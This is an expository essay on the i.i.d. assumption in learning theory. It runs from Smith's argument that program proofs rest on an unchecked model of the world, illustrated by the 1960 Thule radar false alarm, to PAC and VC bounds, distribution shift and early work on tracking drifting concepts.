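# The i.i.d. assumption in learning theory as a model of the world

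## What a proof of a program assumed about the world (1985)

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule fitted to examples will keep working on new cases. For example, engineers fit a spam filter to messages that people have already sorted, then run it on new ones. The classical theorems put an upper bound on how often a fitted rule will go wrong. They rest on the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption that all examples, past and future, come independently from one fixed probability distribution. The theorems do not prove that the world supplies cases this way, so anyone who applies them has to assume it.

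Proofs that a computer program is correct raise a similar problem. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, began with a false alarm and argued that such a proof holds only relative to a model of the world, which the proof does not check. Brian Cantwell Smith worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, taught philosophy at Stanford and, according to the University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith* page, was the first president of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility.

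### The moon over Thule

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) was a chain of three radar sites that the US Air Force began building in 1958 to give North America at least 15 minutes' notice of a Soviet missile attack. The first site to open, at Thule in Greenland, had search radars that sent out two flat fans of radio energy, tilted 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A computer estimated the path of anything that crossed them. On 5 October 1960, days after Thule began operating, the moon rose through the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, through the upper one. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study by Ray, records that this set off alarm level five, then the highest, at the Colorado headquarters of NORAD, the North American Air Defense Command.

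Ray writes that the staff took the alarm for false because the computer had predicted no points of impact. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues agree in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department, and add that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, also took the alarm for false. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* gives a more dramatic account, with bombers poised on the runways. Wright pointed out in *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) that accounts differ on how much panic there was. Official histories have some reason to prefer the calmer version.

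On the cause there is no dispute. The radar pulses travelled some 240,000 miles to the moon and came back, after 2.6 seconds by Time's figure, strongly enough to register as targets. McManus (1996), in *BMEWS*, a memoir by a technician who served at the site, adds that the angles and speeds did not fit the computer's description of a missile, but that the sheer number of returns swamped it anyway. (McManus also puts the command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, where Ray has it in a building at Ent Air Force Base, so the detail may be secondhand.)

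No equipment had failed. The Air Force's requirement of November 1957 had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but Ray's account of it does not mention the moon. Engineers soon devised a permanent filter for lunar echoes. The next false alarms came from vehicles driving near the reflectors and from signal generators that technicians used for maintenance. Later ones came from satellites and their debris, which engineers dealt with by another modification in July 1961.

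### Program, specification and model

Smith told the story in Budapest in the summer of 1985, at a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. The US Defense Department was then paying for research on program verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove programs correct. It was also planning a missile defence whose software would have at least ten million lines, while verifiers could handle programs of several hundred lines. Smith argued that even a proof that the 1960 warning system was correct would not have prevented the trouble with the moon, for reasons unrelated to the system's size.

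This is because a proof of correctness relates a program to its specification. The specification formally states what the program must do, and the program lays down, step by step, how to do it. The proof shows that any machine that follows the program will satisfy the specification. Smith's example is a program for splitting a number into factors. The specification requires, for a given number C, two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The program tries one pair after another and stops at the first that works. It can be proved correct, since it returns a pair only after checking that the product is C, and it is bound to find one because 1 × C = C. The proof is valid even though the program returns 1 and C for every input. Given 14, for example, it returns 1 and 14 instead of the expected 2 and 7.

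Whoever wrote the specification wanted factors other than 1 and C but forgot to write that down. Suppose they add that neither A nor B may equal 1. If the search includes negative numbers, the program can now return −1 and −14. Smith observed that specifications are as liable to error as programs, and that when a proof fails there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program. In practice people adjust both until they agree. He still thought proofs well worth attempting, because the attempt forces people to be explicit and so exposes many simple mistakes.

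His main objection would apply even to a perfect specification. Before writing a specification or a program, people have to choose an environment model, a description of the surrounding world, and they write both in its terms. Traffic lights are designed around a model in which vehicles contain a lot of metal, because the detectors under the road respond to metal, so cyclists often have trouble with them. A model for dosing drugs includes the patient's weight and leaves out the patient's taste in music. A model has to leave things out, because nobody could compute with one that contained everything. But the drug goes into an actual patient, who has all the features the model omits.

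Smith drew three boxes, with the computer on the left, the model in the middle and the world on the right. Logicians have an exact theory of how descriptions relate to a model, called model theory, and program proofs derive from it. Smith said there was no theory of how a model relates to the world, and very little agreement on what one would look like. A proof of correctness therefore shows only that two formal descriptions, written in terms of the same model, agree. He proposed to call this relative consistency, and thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call it correctness. If the designers of the warning system had written a formal specification, they would have written it in terms of their model, which left out the moon's echo. The program could have fully met that specification and still set off the alarm.

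Simulation cannot fill the gap, because the people who build a simulation compute it from the model. It can show how a program runs on the cases they thought of, but if they left the moon out of the model, the simulation will leave it out too. In November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a simulated full-scale Soviet attack. Smith blamed an operator who had mounted a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) traces the error to test software that reached the live display in a way nobody could reproduce. In both accounts, the simulated missiles looked like real ones on the screen, and officers had to check other warning systems to learn that there was no attack.

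In Smith's view, experience with a program justifies trust in it. People accept most programs without proof because the programs have worked reasonably well for a long time in their intended setting, and people expect some failures. A proof can at best add to the assurance this experience gives. Trust is harder to justify for a system such as a missile defence, which nobody can try out in its real setting.

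### Writing the environment down

Verification researchers handled the dependence on surroundings by writing assumptions about them into the theorem, though they did not devise this as an answer to Smith. In *Composing Specifications*, Lamport and Abadi (1993) gave specifications the form "E implies S", where E states what the designers assume of the environment and S states what the system must do. *Open Systems in TLA* gives the example of a circuit built for inputs of 0 and 1. The circuit will not produce a proper output if one wire carries a voltage halfway between them, so E has to rule such voltages out.

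This form also divides responsibility between the program and its environment. Nobody can require the environment to operate correctly, but *A Logical View of Composition* treats the system's obligations as void when the environment does not. The plain implication "E implies S" is slightly too generous, however. Suppose the program breaks its guarantee S at step 5 and the environment breaks the assumption E at step 9. E is false of the run as a whole, so the implication is true, and the program counts as correct although it failed first. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport fixed this by requiring S to remain true at least one step longer than E does.

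For Thule, E might have been the assumption that every strong echo comes from a missile, a meteor or a disturbance in the atmosphere. Writing this down would have allowed a reviewer to object to it, though only one who thought of the moon, and engineers could have compared it with radar records or built a warning for cases where it fails. But stating E would not have made it true. On 5 October E was false, so the implication held, the obligations were void, and the theorem would have been of no use to the officers on duty.

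### Barwise, Ladkin and the scope of the objection

The dispute over what program proofs establish grew heated in 1988, when the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, that verification was impossible in principle. He held that proofs concern abstract objects, while a running computer is a physical thing that people can know only through experience. The logician Jon Barwise tried to calm the quarrel in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), replying that applied mathematics is always in this position. A theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits it. There is usually no mathematical proof of that fit, but people have good grounds for relying on many such models. Barwise called forgetting the difference between a model and what it models the "Fallacy of Identification".

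Barwise then distinguished program correctness from the correctness of a whole computer system. Program correctness requires a model of the computer, which people built and understand, and he thought such models were better than average for applied mathematics. Citing Smith, he said that system correctness also requires models of the environment and the users, and he was much less hopeful about those. He wrote that many of the faults in released software are mismatches between the environment the designers modelled and the one in which the program runs.

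Barwise had quoted a famous claim by C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of verification, that all the consequences of executing a program follow from its text by pure deduction. In the correspondence that followed, Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out that the quotation had dropped Hoare's words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that the missing words settle little, because "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Smith had described the same gap between the world and a model of it.

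The most direct attack on Smith's argument came from Peter Ladkin, who works on aircraft accidents and the logic of specifications. *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin 1996) denied that every system rests on a model in the sense the argument needs. A scale aircraft in a wind tunnel is such a model, because it is a separate object that resembles the real aircraft. The number five is not a model of a bowl of five oranges in that sense, and on one respectable philosophy of mathematics it is a feature of the bowl. A program that computes greatest common divisors is about arithmetic, and its specification can describe arithmetic directly.

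Ladkin also borrowed an argument that Bishop Berkeley had used against John Locke. If designers had access only to models, they could never tell whether a model resembled its object. But they evidently can, at least sometimes, so they have some access to the world itself. In those cases, nothing prevents them from describing the world without a model.

No proof can keep hardware from breaking, so he recommended a conditional specification that either the hardware has failed or the program does P. If the program does not do P, one knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. A similar clause can cover human operators, so that the specification applies if the crew follow their manual.

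These objections defeat the claim in its universal form, and Smith had half conceded this by treating mathematics as a special case. They have much less force against the Thule example. Ladkin himself allows that nobody may be able to establish precisely whether a missile-warning or drug-dosing system does what its users intend. He calls requirements the logical weak point and knows of no clause that would protect them as his conditional protects against broken hardware. The argument from Berkeley is also weaker than it looks, because designers may describe part of the world correctly and still leave out the part that matters.

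Later writers on software have mostly focused on that weak point. Zave, summarizing work with Michael Jackson from the 1990s on requirements and knowledge of the application domain, calls the environment "the only thing" in requirements. In a 2020 column that the blogger egdaylight pairs with Smith's paper, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. She adds that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other.

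### The vocabulary of learned systems

To build a learned system, people supply labelled examples and an algorithm picks a decision rule that fits them. Engineers do not write the rule by hand, and often nobody could write a full specification for it. For example, no one has a formal definition of spam. A candidate rule, which maps an input to a prediction, is called a hypothesis.

Smith's traffic lights will do as an illustration. Suppose that a metal detector under the road gives a reading, high or low, and that the system must predict from it whether anybody is waiting. One hypothesis is "high means somebody, low means nobody". How good it is depends on what turns up at the junction. The figures here are invented:

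| At the lights | Reading | Share of cases now | Share after a cycle lane opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Low | 50% | 40% |
| A car | High | 48% | 40% |
| A bicycle | Low | 2% | 20% |

Each column of percentages is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every kind of case. A case is an input together with its correct label. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it is wrong on a case drawn from a stated distribution. This hypothesis misses every bicycle and gets everything else right, so its error at present is 2 percent.

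Independent draws are like picking slips of paper from a box that holds the cases in these proportions. If someone returns each slip and shakes the box before drawing again, earlier draws have no effect on later ones. The i.i.d. assumption treats every case, whether the system learns from it or meets it years later, as a slip from the same box. Real traffic is not quite like that, since cyclists ride in groups and a queue at one moment makes a queue at the next more likely.

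Nobody at the junction knows the true proportions, so engineers have to estimate the error. They keep some labelled examples out of training as a test set and count the rule's mistakes on them. They cannot use the training examples, because a rule that had memorised them would score perfectly and might be useless elsewhere. With n test cases and a true error of p, the share of mistakes will on average equal p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.02 and n = 1,000, the standard deviation is about 0.0044, so in roughly 19 tests out of 20 the estimate will fall between 1.1 and 2.9 percent.

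This calculation uses both parts of the assumption. The average equals p because every test case comes from the same distribution and so is equally likely to produce a mistake. The spread shrinks as n grows because the cases are independent. If cyclists always arrived ten at a time, 1,000 cases would contain much less independent evidence about them, and the estimate would be less reliable than the formula implies.

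Then the city opens its cycle lane. The left-hand column of percentages is the training distribution, from which the examples came. The right-hand column is the deployment distribution, from which the system now gets its cases. The same hypothesis now has an error of 20 percent. The test and the arithmetic were correct, and the error under the training distribution is still 2 percent.

Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Valiant proved theorems that extend this kind of calculation from one hypothesis to whole classes of them, under the same premise. The theorems can be stated in the verifiers' form: if all cases come independently from one distribution, then the error on future cases will probably stay within a stated bound. This premise has an advantage over a list of meteors and atmospheric disturbances, since nobody needs to know what the distribution is, but it also requires that the distribution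 never change. This raises the question of whether "same distribution" is the learned system's E.

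## The theorems of Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Valiant, and where they use the assumption (1968 to 1989)

The traffic-light engineers chose one hypothesis before they counted its mistakes. A learning algorithm instead picks a hypothesis that fits examples it has already seen, so a good fit may be luck. If 1,000 people each predict ten coin tosses, there is about a 62 percent chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to predict the next ten correctly. A large class of hypotheses can likewise contain one that fits the examples by chance. The theorems give the number of examples that is enough to make this improbable.

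### Valiant's definition of learnability

In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, asked which concepts a machine could learn without being programmed with them. He treated a concept as a Boolean function, a rule that answers yes or no from a list of yes-or-no facts about a case. The learner can call a routine that returns random cases for which the right answer is yes, each as often as it occurs in nature. For some classes of rules, the learner can also ask an oracle, such as a human expert, about particular cases.

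In Valiant's definition, a class of rules is learnable if one algorithm succeeds for every rule in the class and every probability distribution D over the positive cases. For any h the user chooses, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, output a rule that never accepts a negative case and misses positive cases with total probability at most 1/h under D. If h is 100, the algorithm may fail in up to 1 percent of runs, and in the rest its rule may miss up to 1 percent of the positive cases drawn from D. The running time must be at most polynomial in h, the number of variables and the size of the rule.

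Valiant explained the central idea with an urn that holds S types of marble in unknown proportions. The goal is to draw enough marbles that the types not yet seen make up less than 1 percent of the urn. Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, with the same h as before. For ten types and h = 100, this comes to 2,921 draws. The bound holds for any proportions because, as long as the unseen types make up at least 1 percent of the urn, each draw has at least a 1 percent chance of producing a new type, and that can happen only ten times. Types that the sample misses will probably be rare in later draws too, provided those draws come from the same urn.

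Later researchers adjusted the definition. The usual version, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, takes positive and negative cases from a single distribution and allows both false positives and false negatives. It also replaces h with two numbers, ε for the error and δ for the chance of failure. In Servedio's (2025) *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, an algorithm must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. It must do this for every rule in the class, every distribution and every choice of ε and δ. Research in the field focuses mainly on algorithms that do so efficiently.

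Some work on Valiant's original model continues. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) proved that any class learnable in that model has a learner that succeeds simultaneously for every rule consistent with what it has seen. The paper had to build its proof from scratch because standard tools of PAC learning do not fit a guarantee that allows mistakes in only one direction.

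### The bound for a finite class

The simplest theorem of this kind concerns a class of N hypotheses, one of which labels every case correctly. The algorithm receives m examples and returns any hypothesis that agrees with all of them. In their 1989 journal article *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give a short proof that this works, and credit the result to Vapnik and to an earlier paper of their own. In the proof, which follows, a hypothesis is bad if its error is greater than ε.

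1. A bad hypothesis gives the wrong label with probability greater than ε. One random example therefore exposes it with probability greater than ε, and it survives that example with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. It survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m.
3. The class contains at most N bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them survives is at most N(1 − ε)^m.
4. Since 1 − ε is never greater than e^(−ε), this probability is at most N·e^(−εm).
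5. That is no more than δ if m ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)).

If no bad hypothesis survives, the algorithm has to return a good one, whichever of the survivors it picks.

Step 2 needs independence because it multiplies the chances of surviving each of the m examples. If the examples were instead m copies of a single random draw, a bad hypothesis that survived the first would survive them all, so its chance of surviving could be almost 1 − ε however large m is.

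Step 1 requires the examples to come from the same distribution as the cases on which the error counts. It treats the error of a hypothesis as the probability that an example will contradict it, and the two are equal only if one distribution governs both. Otherwise, a hypothesis could be wrong on half the cases in deployment without any of those cases appearing in training. Steps 3 to 5 are valid for any distribution and any kind of dependence, but if the distributions differed, they would start from a false premise.

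### Five hundred animals

*Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, a survey that Valiant wrote with Kearns, Li and others three years after his own paper, illustrates the theory with a learner that has to tell lions from other animals. The learner's hypotheses are conjunctions, lists of conditions that must all be true, such as "is a mammal, is large, has claws and has four legs".

Suppose the learner has 20 yes-or-no variables. Each can appear in a conjunction as it is, appear negated ("does not have a mane") or be absent, so there are N = 3^20 conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. Let ε be 0.05 and δ be 0.01. Then ln N is 21.97 and ln(1/δ) is 4.61. Their sum is 26.58, and dividing by 0.05 gives 531.5, so 532 examples are enough. The 20 variables can describe just over a million different animals, of which the learner has seen at most about one in 2,000.

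The 532 examples are enough because a bad conjunction is very unlikely to fit them all. The probability that it does is at most 0.95^532, or about 1.4 in a trillion. Multiplying this by the 3.5 billion conjunctions shows that the chance of any bad one fitting all the examples is at most about 0.5 percent, which is within the 1 percent allowed. If the 532 examples were all copies of a single example, the same bad conjunction might fit them all with a probability of almost 95 percent.

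Finding a conjunction that fits is easy. The algorithm that Kearns and colleagues describe starts with a list of every variable and its negation, then deletes whatever each positive example contradicts. The first lion, for example, removes "can fly". The algorithm can err by deleting too little. Very small lions may exist but be so rare that the sample contains none, in which case "is large" wrongly stays on the list. The learner will seldom meet such a lion later, so the error rate this adds is small, and ε allows for it. Or every lion in the sample may happen to be one that can walk on two legs. Then "can walk on two legs" stays on the list, and the learner will reject most of the lions it meets. The parameter δ bounds the probability of such an unrepresentative sample.

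The survey also observes that "has claws" might be enough to pick out the lions in a circus, if none of the other animals there have claws. A learner trained on 532 circus animals could return this condition alone, and the theorem's guarantee would hold for that circus. In the wild, the same condition would also classify every leopard and bear as a lion.

### Comparing the sample with a second sample

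Counting hypotheses does not work when a class has infinitely many of them. For example, N is infinite for the rules "the reading is at most a", where a can be any real number. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who worked in Moscow, had solved this problem well before Valiant, whose 1984 paper does not cite them. They announced their results in a short note in 1968 and published the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971).

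Vapnik and Chervonenkis presented the problem as one about probability. Bernoulli had proved that the frequency of an event in independent trials approaches its probability as the number of trials grows. They asked when the frequencies of all the events in a class approach their probabilities together. In learning, each event is that a particular hypothesis is wrong on an example. The event's frequency is the hypothesis's share of mistakes on the training examples, and its probability is the hypothesis's error. If every frequency in the class is within ε of its probability, then the chosen hypothesis's share of training mistakes is within ε of its error, however the algorithm chose it.

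Some classes never reach this state, such as the paper's example of all open sets on the line from 0 to 1. Whatever the sample, this class contains a set made of tiny intervals around the sampled points. The frequency of that set in the sample is 100 percent, but its probability is close to zero if the points are drawn uniformly from the line. A rule that has memorised its training examples fails in much the same way.

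Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore defined a growth function, m(r), as the largest number of ways in which a class of events can divide r points into those inside an event and those outside. For the rules "at most a", m(r) is r + 1, since the boundary can only fall before, between or after the points. They proved that m(r) either equals 2^r for every r, which means that for every size there is some set of points the class can divide in every possible way, or never exceeds r^n + 1, where n is the smallest number of points for which m(n) is less than 2^n.

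Their main theorem applies to a sample of l cases, where l is at least 2/ε². The probability that the sample frequency of at least one event in the class differs from its true probability by more than ε is at most 4·m(2l)·e^(−ε²l/8). If m grows only as a power of l, the exponential factor shrinks faster than m grows, so this probability tends to zero as l increases.

The proof starts by introducing a second, hypothetical sample of l cases from the same distribution. Suppose some hypothesis's share of mistakes in the first sample is more than ε away from its error. Its share in the second sample will be within ε/2 of its error at least half the time, and the two shares will then differ by at least ε/2. So the probability of a misleading first sample is at most twice the probability that the two samples differ this much on some hypothesis. The second probability concerns only the frequencies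 of mistakes in the two samples, so the proof can bound it without comparing either frequency to the unknown error.

Next, the proof puts the 2l cases together and shuffles them. Suppose a rule makes no mistakes on the first 100 cases and ten on the next 100. If all 200 cases came independently from one distribution, every order is equally likely, so the chance that all ten mistakes fall in the second half is about 1 in 1,300. The class may be infinite, but it can divide these 200 cases in only a limited number of ways, and hypotheses that divide them the same way make the same mistakes. Rules of the form "at most a" can divide them in only 201 ways. The probability that some rule with at least ten mistakes makes them all in the second half is therefore at most 201 times 1 in 1,300, or about 15 percent. This bound falls quickly as the sample grows.

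The second sample stands in for future cases. Nobody collects it, but the proof swaps its members with those of the actual sample and assumes that the swaps make no difference. That is true only if each case could just as well have turned up in the other's place. After the city opens its cycle lane, a future bicycle and a past car are no longer interchangeable, and the argument no longer holds. The swapping requires only exchangeability, which means that all orders are equally probable and is a weaker assumption than i.i.d. But the first step needs independence, because there the second sample has to give a good estimate of the true error.

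The second half of the paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for convergence under a given distribution. The expected logarithm of the number of ways the class divides a random sample, divided by the sample size, must tend to zero as the sample grows. This condition is weaker than the bound on the growth function, but it depends on the distribution, so people who do not know the distribution generally cannot check it.

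### VC dimension and the theorem of 1989

Blumer and colleagues joined the two theories through the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have dimension 2. An interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but an interval that contains the outer two of three points must also contain the middle one. Half-planes, the regions on one side of a straight line, have dimension 3, and upright rectangles have dimension 4. All these classes are infinite, so the dimension does not measure the number of hypotheses. The class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite dimension, because enough small intervals can pick out any selection from any number of points.

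The theorem states that, excluding trivial classes and under a mild technical condition, a class is learnable for every distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Learnable here means that one sample size works for every target and every distribution. The algorithm need not be fast, and the article treats Valiant's requirement of feasible computation separately. If the dimension is d, any method that returns a hypothesis from the class consistent with all the examples will succeed when the number of examples is at least the larger of (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε).

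The article uses a simple case to show how a finite sample can be enough to learn from an infinite class. Suppose men count as being of "medium build" if they weigh between 150 and 185 pounds and stand between 5 feet 4 and 6 feet tall. On a chart of weight against height, these men fill a rectangle. A learner that does not know the limits can draw the smallest rectangle around the medium-built men in its sample. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so all the mistakes fall in the margin between them. Suppose a strip along each side of the true rectangle is just wide enough to have probability ε/4. If the sample contains a man from every strip, the margin has probability at most ε. The chance that m independent draws all miss a particular strip is at most (1 − ε/4)^m, and summing over the four strips shows that (4/ε)·ln(4/δ) examples are enough. With the same ε and δ as for the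 lions, that is 480. The proof works for any distribution of heights and weights, but the men the learner classifies later must come from the same distribution as the sample.

To show that an infinite dimension rules out learning, the article spreads the probability equally over d points that the class can label in every possible way. A learner that has seen m of these points has no information about the labels of the others, because every combination is still possible. Averaged over all the labellings, its error is at least (d − m)/(2d). With 1,000 such points and 500 examples, this is 25 percent. If the dimension is infinite, such sets exist in every size, so no fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee a low error.

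For the rules "at most a", which have dimension 1, the 1989 theorem requires 1,284 examples with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, while the 1971 bound requires about 56,400. The 1971 bound is larger because it guarantees a reliable estimate of the error of every hypothesis in the class, including those that fit the examples badly. The 1989 theorem assumes that some hypothesis in the class is perfect, and Blumer and colleagues acknowledge that larger samples may be necessary if the labels contain errors or if no hypothesis fits. No hypothesis can be perfect at the traffic lights, because an empty road and a bicycle both give a low reading, and most practical problems are probably more like this example than the one with the lions.

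### Any distribution, as long as it stays the same

Valiant's definition and both bounds are distribution-free, meaning they hold for every distribution. Kearns and colleagues saw this as an improvement on earlier methods of statistical pattern recognition, many of which assumed a particular distribution that might not resemble anything in nature.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing a book by Valiant in SIAM News (2013), explained how this is possible. A learner that studies a random sample of animals might conclude that mammals are warm-blooded, have hair, suckle their young and bear them live. The rule is wrong about platypuses and echidnas, which lay eggs, but it is approximately correct because they are rare. If the sample instead comes from a distribution in which 99.9 percent of the mammals are platypuses and echidnas, the learner will probably conclude that mammals lay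 eggs, and this rule is approximately correct under that distribution. Because the rule is judged on the same distribution that the sample came from, the learner needs no prior assumption about what that distribution is.

The example also shows that the guarantee may be of little use. On a farm, the egg-laying rule rejects every cow, sheep and pig. The theorem was correct for the strange distribution, but it applies to all distributions alike, so it could not show that this one was strange. A 5 percent bound on the error also does not show which cases the rule gets wrong.

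Bartlett and Williamson (1991), in *Investigating the Distribution Assumptions in the Pac Learning Model*, gave the two premises separate names. Distribution-independence requires the algorithm to learn under any distribution. Distribution-invariance is the premise that the examples and the cases met in use have the same distribution. They thought distribution-independence was too strict, and proposed that learners should only have to handle distributions that meet a standard of "reasonableness". Their objection has some merit, since the proof about infinite dimension depends on a distribution constructed to defeat the learner. But relaxing the requirement would not help the person at the farm, whose problem is with invariance.

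Textbooks tend to state invariance and independence together. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, states immediately before the PAC result the assumption that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution as the population.

### Valiant on natural inputs

Valiant did not regard this dependence on one distribution as a defect. At the end of the 1984 paper, he imagined a world of robots and elephants in which one robot can recognise elephants. If its rule is of a learnable kind, it can teach the other robots by calling out "elephant" whenever one appears. Their rules must agree with its own on the overwhelming majority of natural inputs but can differ on unnatural ones, so "descriptions of all possible worlds are not necessary". Valiant concluded that if concepts are short programs that sort natural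 inputs, people who share a concept need not agree about bizarre hypothetical cases, and philosophical thought experiments that involve such cases may be meaningless.

This offers a way around part of the difficulty that Smith described a year later. The designers in Smith's example had to decide what to put in their model of the world, and they left out the moon. Valiant's learner learns from a sample instead, and the sample will probably include lunar echoes if the moon rises through the radar beams often enough to matter. But people still have to choose the variables. The junction's designers chose a metal detector, and no number of examples will enable a rule based only on its high and low readings to tell a bicycle from an empty road.

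"Natural" also has a narrower meaning in the theorem than in ordinary speech. An input is natural to the extent that it is probable under the distribution that generates the examples. Moonrise is a natural event, but if engineers had trained a warning system on recordings from days when the moon stayed out of the radar beams, the moon's echo would have been an unnatural input in this sense, and the theorem's guarantee would not have covered the system's response to it.

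Kearns and colleagues stated the condition more exactly, writing that the model assumes nothing about the distribution of examples "except that it is time-invariant". The exception takes up half a sentence in a paper mostly about which classes of formulas an algorithm can learn efficiently. That emphasis was reasonable for complexity theorists, since a changing distribution would have made an already difficult question harder. Servedio defends the premise more generally, arguing that experience may be useful only in surroundings similar or identical to those where the learner acquired it. An animal that has learned which plants to eat in the savannah may not benefit from that knowledge in a rain forest.

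Valiant (2013) calls this premise the Invariance Assumption in *Probably Approximately Correct*, the book that Davis reviewed. It requires that the setting in which people apply a generalization not be fundamentally different from the one in which they formed it. Valiant says that induction is not logically fail-safe, and that nobody should expect old lessons to carry over if the world suddenly changes. He also advises caution when applying expertise from one environment in another. His example is Kofi Annan, who came from Africa to study in Minnesota, thought the local students' ear muffs ridiculous, and bought a pair after walking around on a cold day.

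Valiant lists three possible explanations for the failure to foresee the financial crisis of 2008. The world may have been changing so randomly that the past held no reliable information about the future. The information may have been there but too complex for anyone to extract in practice. Or prediction may have been feasible, and people used the wrong algorithm or the wrong data. PAC learning was designed to deal with the second and third possibilities, but the first violates its premise. The Invariance Assumption is also looser than the theorems, because it allows the distribution to change as long as the new one is not fundamentally different, while the theorems require the same distribution and have no term for such a change.

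### When a rare region becomes common

A rule's error rate can rise sharply if the distribution changes. Suppose a rule is always wrong in one region of cases, such as bicycles at a junction or egg-laying mammals, and always right everywhere else. If that region holds 1 percent of cases in training and 30 percent in deployment, the rule's error rate rises from 1 percent to 30 percent.

| Cases | Share in training | Share in deployment | Importance weight | The rule's answers |
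|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rare region | 1% | 30% | 30 | Always wrong |
| Everything else | 99% | 70% | 0.71 | Always right |

The rule has an error of 1 percent under the training distribution, well below the 5 percent allowed for the lion conjunctions. Its error in deployment is 30 percent, although the rule, like the one at the traffic lights, has not changed.

The importance weight in the table is a case's probability in deployment divided by its probability in training. It leads to a general limit on the damage. Write P(z) for the probability of a case z in training, Q(z) for its probability in deployment and w(z) for the weight Q(z)/P(z). Let W be the largest weight of any case. The error in deployment is the sum of Q(z) over all the cases that the rule gets wrong. Since Q(z) = w(z)·P(z), and no weight is greater than W, this sum is at most W times the sum of P(z) over the same cases.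 That second sum is the error under the training distribution. Therefore:

deployment error ≤ W × training-distribution error

In the first example, W is 30, so the limit is 30 × 1 percent, or 30 percent. At the traffic lights, the weight of a bicycle is 20/2 = 10, and the error rises from 2 to 20 percent. Both rules reach the limit because all their mistakes are in the cases whose share grows most. If the mistakes in the first example were all in the other 99 percent of cases, the error would fall in deployment from 1 percent to about 0.7 percent.

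The limit can be combined with the bound for a finite class. To keep the deployment error below ε, it is enough to keep the error under the training distribution below ε/W, and this takes W times as many examples. For the conjunctions over 20 variables, with W = 30, the number rises from 532 to 15,947. (Someone who knew every weight could do better by using the weights to correct the training itself.)

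If a case can occur in deployment but had probability zero in training, its weight has zero in the denominator, so no finite W exists and the inequality gives no limit. The same happens if labels change, because a case includes its label. If a kind of message that everyone used to accept starts to count as spam, that message labelled spam is a case that had probability zero in training.

Even when W is finite, its value has to come from outside the theory. The original theorems require no knowledge of the distribution, but to use the inequality, people must know how far the deployment distribution can depart from the training distribution. They cannot learn this from training examples alone, because those all come from the training distribution.

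## Guarantees for data that drift, depend on each other or are chosen by an opponent (from 1986)

Two years after Valiant's paper, Schlimmer and Granger objected in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (1986) that most work on learning from examples assumed that concepts are stable over time. A fox has to revise its idea of a rabbit when the rabbit's coat turns brown in summer, and a volcanic eruption can make signs that used to predict rain unreliable. Over the next decade, some theorists let the distribution change, others let the examples depend on each other, and others did without a distribution altogether, but they all had to replace the assumption they dropped with another.

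### Slow drift

Schlimmer and Granger's program STAGGER gives each feature, such as a low barometer, two weights: one for how much its presence raises the odds of rain, and one for how much its absence lowers them. The program updates both weights from running counts after every case, and combines features into new ones when the simple ones do not predict well. When a prediction fails, the learner must distinguish noise from a change in the concept being learned. Schlimmer and Granger tested STAGGER by experiment, and others proved bounds on how fast a concept can change if a learner is to track it.

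Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, assumed that no event's probability changes by more than a fixed amount U from one example to the next. The upper bound on the error at first falls in proportion to d/t, where d is the VC dimension and t the number of examples, then levels off at a value that depends on d and U.

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, kept the distribution of inputs fixed and let the correct rule move. They compared the learner to a Rip van Winkle who wakes for one day at a time, and asked how long he can nap before he loses touch with the world. An opponent chooses the input distribution and the whole sequence of correct rules in advance, but successive rules may disagree on at most a share Δ of the inputs. The learner keeps only its m most recent examples and predicts with the hypothesis that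 makes the fewest mistakes on them. Its chance of a mistake on the next case is at most ε if

Δ ≤ c·ε² / (d·ln(1/ε)),

where c is a constant. The formula comes from two requirements on m. The window needs about (d/ε)·ln(1/ε) examples, much as in the theorem of Blumer and colleagues, to expose the bad hypotheses. But an example from i steps ago carries the label of a rule i steps old, which may differ from the present rule on a share iΔ of the inputs. On average the present rule therefore disagrees with up to a share Δ(m + 1)/2 of the window. That share has to be small compared with ε, or the learner cannot tell the correct rule from a bad one. Putting the required m into this condition gives the formula, apart from the constant.

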